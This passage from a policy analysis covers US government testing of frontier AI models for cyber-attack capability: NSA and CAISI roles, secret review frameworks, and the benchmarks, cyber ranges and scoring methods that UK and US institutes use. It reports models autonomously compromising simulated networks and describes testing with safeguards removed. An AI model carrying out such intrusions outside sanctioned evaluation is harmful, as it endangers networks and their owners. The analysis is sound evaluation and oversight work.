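Officials were fighting over these roles before Trump signed the order. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, described an administration "sharply split" over a plan to give the intelligence agencies a bigger part in evaluating models. The order gave the plan's supporters much of what they wanted, but Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that White House officials were still fighting over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public gets to see.

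The case for the NSA rests on its knowledge, much of it secret, of what attackers can already do. A score on a hacking test means little unless it is compared with that baseline. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network in a week. If a hostile government's hackers already do it in a day, the model adds little to the danger from that government, though it may add a great deal to the danger from amateurs. The NSA also employs experts in breaking into systems, who can judge whether a clever technique is a serious threat. And a secret benchmark is harder to game, because developers can't train their models on tasks they haven't seen.

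But the agency's expertise also gives it a conflict of interest. Intelligence agencies use unpatched flaws to spy on foreign targets, so a model that is very good at finding such flaws is both a danger to warn people about and a tool the agency might want. The order sets no rule for weighing those two interests.

Supporters of a civilian body value openness. Such a body can publish its methods, so developers and researchers can find mistakes in them. If the benchmark is secret, a developer that thinks its model was placed on the wrong side of the threshold may have no way to show it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, thought few people would object to the order's individual security measures, but criticised the order for gaps in transparency and accountability.

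The other argument for CAISI is continuity, since it already has working relationships with developers and has tested earlier models. The centre's instability weakens that argument. It has had three names in three years, and its last permanent director stayed only three months. Being civilian also doesn't make it independent if its staff answer informally to the White House.

To some extent the two sides are talking about different jobs. The NSA could judge what a model would do for a particular enemy, which requires secret information, while CAISI could measure how much better a model is than last year's, which mostly doesn't. This roughly matches their official duties. But it only works if CAISI has enough staff and can publish its findings, and both were in doubt in the autumn of 2026.

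There may also be no agency with enough people. Rajeev Gupta of the insurance company Cowbell said in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) that it was unclear which agency had the expertise and staff to evaluate models as fast as AI advances. He suggested copying the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry created after the Three Mile Island accident. AI companies would supply money, staff and equipment, and the government would supply the authority. The drawback is that the companies would fund the body that judges them.

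### Outside assessors

The order appears to give independent evaluators no role. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thought this was a mistake because government testers alone may not keep up with the number of new models. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, he proposed access standards that would let qualified outsiders do some of the testing. His colleague Joe O'Brien wanted a reserve of experts who already had security clearances, since the government hires and clears people too slowly for an emergency.

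The Federation of American Scientists worries more about errors than about workload. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. If the benchmark left out an important kind of attack, a model that excelled at that attack could score below the threshold, and the official who had approved the benchmark would have little reason to look again. The director must consult CISA and two White House officials, so the decision is somewhat less solitary than the federation implies. But they are all part of the same administration, and none can overrule the director.

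The federation wants the defence department to appoint outside assessors from its federally funded research centres. Outside institutions run these centres for the government, and examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Several have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies building the benchmark. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for government use. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

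This would protect the process from the developers' influence better than from the NSA's. The federation's listed research centres work under contract to the defence department, which includes the NSA, so an assessor might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark was wrong. A cautious second opinion from people with the right clearances would still be better than none.

The federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This answers the concern about money better than the concern about time, since the government gets a covered model for at most 30 days before trusted partners do. If an assessor needed sole access for ten of those days, the agencies would have at most twenty left. Assessors could avoid most of the delay by checking the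 benchmark before any particular model arrives.

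## Agreements with developers and access to unreleased models

No American or British law requires developers to hand over unreleased models for testing, so both governments rely on agreements. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A framework the White House finished in August 2026 added a second route by giving the NSA and other agencies up to 30 days of access to a developer's most capable closed models before trusted partners get them. NIST has published outlines of the CAISI agreements, but most public knowledge of the August framework comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

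### CAISI's agreements

The first two agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The memoranda also covered joint research on measuring dangerous abilities and reducing the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

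*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. If a company had withheld a model, the government could have done little except complain.

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Howard Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda.

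The administration did not disclose the details of these agreements, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. According to NIST's outline, however, the agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and other research. They also allow testing in classified environments, which the 2024 announcement had not mentioned, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

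NIST also wrote that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply such models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted similar terms in 2024. NIST's wording doesn't support this, because it describes a common practice rather than an obligation, and the 2024 announcement doesn't mention removing safeguards. Some of CAISI's evaluations may therefore have used models with their safeguards on, which would make a low cyber score hard to interpret.

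By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The total includes evaluations done after release, and NIST did not say how many tested hacking. NIST gave the figure on the day it announced the three new agreements, so the total presumably reflects work done before them.

In return, developers receive feedback they can use to improve their products, from testers who may know things about real attackers that the company doesn't. The Congressional Research Service saw a similar bargain in the June order. Companies that take part may work more closely with defence and civilian agencies on security, but they may also face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about several companies' models would also be an attractive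 target for thieves.

CAISI's position as a partner is also slightly precarious. Congress had not written the centre into law by May 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), although some members had introduced bills to do so. That spring, the administration forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he started as the centre's director.

### Britain's arrangements

UK AISI's access began with the promise that nine companies made at Bletchley Park, and it lasts only as long as developers cooperate.

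They were still cooperating in July 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that month with key cyber classifiers switched off. This suggests that British testers get versions with fewer safeguards than those sold to the public. It doesn't prove that they get early access, because OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July and the tests may have come afterwards.

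The American framework could make British access harder, because it may restrict sharing with foreign governments. Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The British government did not respond to Axios's questions, and the European Union declined to comment.

If Britain counted as a trusted partner and had no other route to early access, UK AISI would get a covered model after the American review, at the same time as the banks and power companies. If the framework barred sharing with foreign governments, the institute might have to wait for the public release. Either would be a step back from the 2024 arrangement, in which the two countries' institutes tested the same unreleased models and compared their findings.

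### The drafting of the August framework

The Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in mid-July. The three companies sent back joint edits, according to 杨's *报道：特朗普政府即将敲定AI自愿监管框架*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, dates the edits to late July.

In one request that has become public, the companies asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. In an A/B test, a developer gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. This could be a significant concession, because if the users include members of the public, some people outside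 the company could be using a model before the government has reviewed it. It is unclear whether such a test would count as a release.

A White House official said on 3 August that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

The Information reported that the National Cyber Director's office invited company staff to the White House the next day to go through the finished version. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the meeting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had edited a draft, and therefore did not know before the meeting which of their changes had been kept.

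Accounts of who attended differ a little. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. Nolan adds Google, but her source said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts could be right if there was more than one session, and Axios refers to "meetings".

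It is also unclear whether the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Nolan writes that they did, but the White House announced no agreement, and Campus Technology found no participant who had publicly described one. The companies may have accepted the framework in principle without committing any particular model to it.

### What the framework contains

The White House decided not to publish the framework. Some of its terms follow from the June order, which is public. The rest are known from unnamed people who talked to reporters, mainly for Axios' *Scoop*.

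| Term | Basis |
|---|---|
| Developers can ask whether a model is covered | Official: June order |
| The government gets access for up to 30 days before trusted partners do | Official: June order |
| Confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property protections apply | Official: June order |
| Covered models are closed, state of the art and a national security risk | Unnamed sources: Axios |
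| "State of the art" and "national security risk" have no clear definition | Unnamed sources: Axios, Nolan |
| The framework excludes open-weight models | Unnamed sources: Axios, Nolan |
| Models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them | Unnamed sources: Axios |
| Employees' access is limited during the review | Unnamed sources: Axios |
| Officials from several agencies carry out the review | Unnamed sources: Axios |
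| Developers should submit versions close to release | Unnamed sources: Axios, on advice given around the meeting |

The reported definition of a covered model does not quite match the June order, which covers a model if it passes a classified threshold of cyber capability. The definition's "national security risk" is much vaguer than that, and its "state of the art" is relative, so a model could stop qualifying because a competitor released a better one. Perhaps the classified threshold defines these terms.

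The storage rules are meant to prevent someone from stealing a model while the government has it. But the reports don't make clear whether the secure environments belong to the government or to the developer. If the developer hosts the model on its own machines and lets testers connect to it, fewer copies exist, but the developer might be able to watch what the testers do, which an intelligence agency running secret tests would probably dislike.

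The most surprising term is the limit on employees, which Nolan takes to mean that a company's own staff would have restricted use of their model while the government evaluates it. AI companies often use new models internally well before releasing them, and Nolan notes that many earlier proposals for governing AI overlooked this. If her reading is right, the rule would partly fill that gap, but only for 30 days, and staff could have been using the model for months before the review began. The rule would also fit oddly with the A/B testing concession, because a company could show a model to some customers while restricting its own engineers.

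There is good reason to submit a version close to release, because an early version may lack dangerous abilities that the finished model will have, and a test could miss them. But testing a nearly finished model leaves less time to fix whatever the testers find. Nolan reports that submitting a version close to release was roughly the practice in July, and Semafor had reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way.

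For example, if a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 1 September. But the developer would have to ask in August or earlier whether the model is covered, and officials would need to test the model to answer. It isn't public how long that testing takes or whether it counts towards the 30 days.

If the testers then needed two weeks to run the main tests and write up the results, the developer would hear about any serious problem on 15 September and have 16 days to fix it before the partners expected the model. Adding a filter in that time seems feasible, but retraining the model and testing it again would probably mean postponing the release. The developer could also refuse to postpone, because the order gives officials no power to delay a release.

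The list of trusted partners is not public either. A dispute in the spring of 2026 hints at how developers and officials might disagree over it. Anthropic wanted to give Claude Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, and the White House opposed the plan, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Officials cited national security. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government, which suggests they cared about their own access as well as public safety.

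### Open-weight models and smaller developers

Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back, so a test before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release, but that doesn't explain why their developers can't ask for a test beforehand.

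Nobody has given a public reason for the exclusion. The design may not suit open models, because storing a model securely and then releasing it to selected partners makes little sense if anyone will soon be able to download it. Industry pressure is another possibility. Axios reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, met Lutnick and President Trump in the week before the meeting, and that Nvidia staff took part in the meeting itself. There is no direct evidence that Huang asked for the exclusion.

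Nolan points out that the framework leaves out the models that most worry American officials, the open-weight releases from China's Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Including them would have achieved little, because a Chinese developer is very unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model. Once the weights are public, officials can download them without an agreement, and CAISI has already evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, but attackers can download the same weights on the same day. Excluding open-weight models matters more for American developers, who might have been willing to give early warning of their releases.

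Those developers are divided about what it means for them. Some people see an advantage for companies trying to catch up, because they will face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". According to Nolan, even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did.

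Smaller companies also complain that their largest competitors helped write rules that the smaller companies cannot read. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework. Semafor noted that a company that was not briefed might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Large developers already have security teams and government contacts, as Campus Technology observed, while a small one may struggle to get through a classified evaluation. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework.

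The complaint about secrecy seems stronger than the one about government approval. Customers can't easily prefer approved models without knowing which models the government has reviewed or what counted as a good result, and the framework provides no public list or label. That could change if developers started to advertise their reviews. A small company building a closed model has a more immediate problem, because it can't tell whether to plan for a month of review.

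### Models reviewed so far

The government was reviewing new models before the framework existed. Forlini reports that in June it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July. On 21 July Google said it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

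The Anthropic case shows that officials have some leverage even without a right to demand a model. Export controls restrict where a company can send its product, so a developer with foreign customers has a strong reason to cooperate. The controls could also affect British testing, since giving UK AISI an American model means sharing it with a foreign government. Nolan's account of the July tests suggests that the institute got access to Mythos 5 anyway.

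It is much harder to say which models have gone through the framework since August. The White House has not named any, and in October Conner still listed which models the framework covers among the open questions. Part of the reason may be the nondisclosure terms that the framework is supposed to set, which, depending on how they are written, might prevent a developer from announcing that its model is covered. Even when a developer mentions a government review, as Google did in July, the statement may reveal only that officials had access, and not which tests they ran or the results.

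Private auditors may soon examine developers too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a September accord with the White House that commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). When the White House presented the accord, Vice-President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

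In December the six companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors will work for the companies they examine, so hiring them does not in itself give the government access to any model. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six.

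## How a directive becomes a set of test tasks

Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to assess "advanced cyber capabilities". Testers can't measure these directly, so they count things like the flags a model retrieves, the steps it completes in a simulated attack or the working exploits it produces. To design such a test, they choose the skills that matter, build tasks that need those skills, decide what counts as success and work out how hard each task is. The American government keeps its own choices secret, so the best evidence of how officials do this comes from the test suites that UK AISI and CAISI have described in public.

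### What is public about the American benchmark

The order keeps the benchmark and its threshold classified, though agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers. When the White House finished the wider testing framework in August, it did not disclose the testing metrics or say when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

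The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. In September the government sent it 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) learned little from the pages beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, despite its agreement with the nonprofit that month. Even a complete victory in court might not reveal the benchmark, because the act exempts properly classified information.

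Outsiders therefore don't know how many tasks the benchmark has, whether the model works alone or helps a human, or what counts as success. It could reuse tasks that CAISI has already described or contain nothing like them.

### Britain's graded tasks

UK AISI's "narrow cyber suite" is a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The tasks test skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its original code). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used 71 of the institute's capture-the-flag tasks and scored each as pass or fail.

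The institute sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It also gives each task in the narrow suite a length, the time a human expert would need to finish it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, staff timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks. For the rest they used experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. The lengths give a finer scale than the four levels, and the institute uses them to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a stated reliability.

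The time a person needs for a task is an imperfect guide to how difficult a model will find it. Models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and they easily complete some that people find hard. Human times are also expensive to collect, since timing an eight-hour task takes up an expert's whole working day. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and the institute has only a few human times for those six. The longest takes 12 hours, so a model that could do 12 hours of expert work might get the same perfect score as one that could do a week of it.

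### Britain's cyber ranges

"The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four sections. The model starts with access to the network, as if an intruder had already got in, and testers record what share of the 32 steps it completes. Every step counts the same, however hard it is, so a model that improves from 10 steps to 20 hasn't necessarily doubled in ability.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. An attack on these computers could damage machinery or stop a plant, which is presumably why the institute wanted a separate test.

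The institute deliberately left a route through its early ranges for the model to find. This guarantees that a solution exists and gives the designers a list of steps to score. It also makes the test easier than attacking many real networks, where defenders have tried to close every route.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a harder range without a planted route. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The model's single objective is to gain administrative control of the research systems, and it gets no further guidance.

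Removing the planted route makes the range more realistic but harder to score, because without a planned path the designers have no list of steps to give credit for. The published results for Zero Energy therefore consist mostly of whether a model succeeded, how long it took and what it cost. A model that got most of the way would count as a failure, the same as one that got nowhere, unless testers read the records of each attempt.

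### CAISI's published benchmarks

CAISI's main published cyber test is CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI took them from a cybersecurity training platform developed at Arizona State University, so it could build a large collection without writing every task itself. The score is the percentage of challenges a model solves.

CAISI also uses ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model receives each vulnerability and has to develop an exploit for it, so the benchmark doesn't measure skill at finding flaws. Because all 41 are in V8, the results provide detailed evidence about one important target but weaker evidence about others.

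ExploitBench awards credit for milestones on the way to a full exploit. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% without reaching the final milestone on any of the 41 tasks. It would have scored zero if only complete exploits counted. Partial credit is more useful for tracking progress, but counting only complete exploits is closer to what an attacker would care about.

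To combine results from several benchmarks, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It then estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task, choosing the values that best fit the record of passes and failures. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

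*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it succeeds half the time. On the scale that CAISI publishes, another 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model 400 points above a task's difficulty therefore has odds of ten to one, or a success rate of about 91%.

With this method CAISI can compare models that took different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests. CAISI can also use it to estimate results from incomplete testing. It estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the 285 challenges from a subset of them, and Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which gave a wider margin of error.

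The formula gives each model a single ability score, so a model that is excellent at one kind of attack and poor at the rest could get an unremarkable rating. That is acceptable for ranking models but risky for deciding which ones are dangerous, because an attacker can choose the kind of attack the model is good at.

### NIST's draft practices

In January 2026 CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to running such tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and covers language models and agents in general. NIST acknowledged that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and asked readers when other kinds of evaluation would be more useful.

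A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, recommends a family of statistical models that can often estimate the uncertainty in a score more precisely. NIST demonstrated them with results from 22 language models on three general benchmarks, none of which tests hacking.

Neither document appears to be mainly about how to build a good offensive cyber task. A July 2026 guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, explicitly leaves out how evaluators should build their own tests. It refers readers to NIST's draft, among other documents, for the extra problems that agents raise. Cyber test designers therefore rely heavily on their own expertise and on what other designers choose to publish.

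### Isolated skills or whole attacks

A failure on an isolated task usually shows which skill a model lacks. But a model can do well on such tasks and still be unable to carry out an attack. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a private company that tests models for hacking ability, reports that models commonly perform well on individual tasks and then fail when they have to put tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that isolated tests underestimate the risk. But this problem seems to make them overestimate it, because a model that can perform each step but can't join the steps together will look more dangerous in an isolated test than it is.

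Testers use whole attacks to measure whether a model can join the steps, but if it gets stuck on one step, they can't measure how well it would handle the later ones. When the UK AI Security Institute first ran Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided almost no evidence of its ability to attack industrial equipment, which the range was designed to measure. Designers can reduce this problem by starting some attempts further along. The institute plans a similar approach for the next version of Zero Energy, which will have one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

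Ranges also provide a small sample. McFadyen and colleagues count The Last Ones as one task, compared with 71 in the capture-the-flag set. Ten attempts at it show how reliably a model can attack that network, but they are much weaker evidence about other networks. UK AISI left its ranges out of its time horizon estimates because it had only two at the time.

Most serious evaluators now use both isolated challenges and whole scenarios. Irregular adds a third kind of test, FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular combined FrontierCyber with whole scenarios and 22 isolated challenges. Testing on real products avoids the worry that a simulation is too easy, but designers can't know in advance whether a product contains a flaw, so a model's failure to find one is hard to interpret.

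All of these tests mainly measure what a model does by itself. They don't measure how much it helps a human attacker (uplift), and a model that gets stuck halfway through a range might still be very useful to a competent criminal. NIST started public work on measuring uplift only in November 2026, with a draft it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026; "SI" stands for super intelligence).

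### Public or private tasks

Anyone can run a public benchmark, so other testers can check the results a government gets on it. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues that a lack of open, reproducible cyber ranges has held back systematic testing. It provides a common interface through which different agents can attempt the same tasks with the same instructions and limits.

A model may succeed at a task only because its training data included the task or a solution to it. In July 2026, NIST began a testing programme that avoids this problem by using blind test data (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't help with cyber testing yet (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

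CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests how much the choice of tasks can affect how capable a model looks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's suite, which included private tasks, it looked like a model released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its suite before seeing the results, so it could not have picked tests because the model did badly on them.

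Some of that gap may come from memorized answers, but DeepSeek could also have chosen benchmarks that suited its model. CAISI described two of its tests, one on abstract reasoning and one on software engineering, as held out and uncontaminated. It did not describe the 285 hacking challenges that way. Those came from an existing training platform, so some models may well have seen solutions to them.

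CAISI also checked its own work by reproducing DeepSeek's reported score on a well-known public science benchmark. The match was evidence that it had set the model up correctly. CAISI could not have made that comparison with only private tasks, so a mixed suite seems better than a purely public or purely private one.

### Fixed suites or new ones

Testers who keep the same tasks for years can compare each model with all the earlier ones. But once models solve nearly every task, their scores are too similar to show which is more capable. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks in the British narrow suite on every attempt. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concluded that capture-the-flag tests may be approaching this point, and recommended testing in environments with active defenders.

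UK AISI has kept its old suite in use by holding models to a low token budget, which limits how much they can read and write. This keeps the results comparable with those of earlier models, but they understate what the newest models can do.

The alternative is to build a harder test, which takes time. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range and expected it to stay difficult for a while, but models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute could not quantify how much harder Zero Energy was than The Last Ones, so the new result can't simply extend the old trend.

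Two lines of research might help. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes a way to score the difficulty of a whole scenario, though at version 0.5 it is still early work. *RangeFactory* (2026) uses a group of AI agents to build ranges automatically, and it produced 1,148 of them from 287 sequences of attack steps, far more than any institute could build by hand. However, these ranges use only publicly known flaws, and each has a single sequence of steps from start to finish, so they would not replace a range like Zero Energy.

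The American agencies will face the same problem. The order requires them to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so they can presumably replace its tasks. But if the new tasks are harder and the required score stays the same, a model that would have been covered in August might not be covered in December.

### From a score to a threshold

Testers can rank models without deciding which ones are dangerous. But to set a threshold, officials have to decide how high a score must be before the government acts, and they can't determine that from test results alone. They need a reason to think that something important changes around that score, such as amateurs becoming able to do what once took a skilled team.

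OpenAI publishes a definition of "Critical", its top level of cyber risk. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. The definition describes abilities that would be a concern, but testers must still decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a target must be.

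UK AISI said that its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. OpenAI's definition of Critical and the main features of the range are both public, so an outsider can disagree, for example by arguing that a network with no security team watching it isn't well protected.

A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain cases. Suppose officials set the threshold at half of a 40-task benchmark, and a model solves 18 tasks, or 45%. If the tasks are a random sample of the work officials care about, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points. The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%, so it may be above or below the threshold. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 380 tasks, and long, realistic tasks take the longest to build.

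Officials then have to decide whether to cover every model that might be over the threshold, which means reviewing some harmless ones, or only models that are clearly over it, which could mean missing a dangerous one. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, which is a cautious way to handle the doubt. Nobody outside the government knows which approach the NSA's director takes.

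McFadyen and colleagues found that scores also depend on the test's set-up, including how much computing a model may use and how many times it may submit an answer. The same model could therefore score above or below a threshold unless officials fix these conditions in advance. If the benchmark has several parts, they must also decide whether a model needs a high average to reach the threshold or whether excelling at one kind of attack is enough.

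Outsiders can test a released model on ExploitBench and compare it with others. They still can't tell whether the model should be covered, because they don't know the tasks, the conditions, the required score or the reason for that score.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

Offensive tests are worth keeping private because a realistic task may come with a working solution that an attacker could copy. The benchmark might also contain unpatched flaws or show which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous. Academic researchers take similar precautions on a smaller scale. RangeFactory uses only publicly known flaws, but its exploit guides and full attack records remain under a controlled, research-only policy.

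The objection to secrecy is that outsiders cannot find the mistakes. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secrecy leads to "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency" and creates opportunities for corruption.

Even experienced designers make mistakes. In Zero Energy, a network configuration error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute disclosed the error, so readers can allow for it. CAISI has noted that its scores on a popular software engineering benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in set-up. It could notice this because others had run the same test. The NSA can have colleagues with security clearances check its work, but many other researchers have never seen its tasks, so it can't compare its scores with theirs.

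Officials could publish a lot without publishing the tasks. UK AISI has disclosed how many steps The Last Ones has, how long it takes a human, how testers score it and how it is easier than a real network. The equivalent facts about the American benchmark would be of little use to an attacker. Publishing the required score is riskier, because a developer that knew it could submit a version of its model that fell just short. But that risk doesn't justify hiding the number of tasks, the broad skills they cover or the margin of error.

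## How the tests are set up and run

A run is one attempt by a model at one task. Before it starts, testers choose which version of the model to use, which safeguards to switch off, what tools and instructions to give the agent, and how much text it may read and write (its token budget). These choices can affect the result as much as the model itself does. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models could complete hacking tasks of about two hours on one token budget and about 14 hours on a budget 20 times larger. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate the same improvement would have taken more than a year.

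The UK AI Security Institute published these conditions for its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview:

| Test | Token budget per attempt | Attempts | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks, two easier levels | 2.5 million | 5 per task | Average success rate |
| Capture-the-flag tasks, two harder levels | 50 million | 5 per task | Average success rate |
| The Last Ones | 100 million | 10 | Average steps, and number of full completions |

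### Model versions

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. The first completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed Cooling Tower. AISI later reported that the second completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the first completions of Cooling Tower are harder to explain that way.

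A single review before release can miss changes the developer makes to the model afterwards. Suppose officials test a model on 1 September and find it just below their threshold, but the developer keeps training it until 1 October. The result then applies to a version that the public will never use. Testing a nearly finished version helps, but the developer can still update the model after releasing it. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require a second review when that happens, though CAISI's agreements allow assessments after release.

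Published scores can also be harder to compare because two scores under the same model name may come from slightly different versions of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch.

An open-weight model can also come in compressed forms. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a version that stores the model's parameters less precisely, because Z.ai seemed to offer that version to its own users. CAISI reproduced two of the company's reported scores to check that the compression had not made the model noticeably worse.

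### Safeguards and maximum ability

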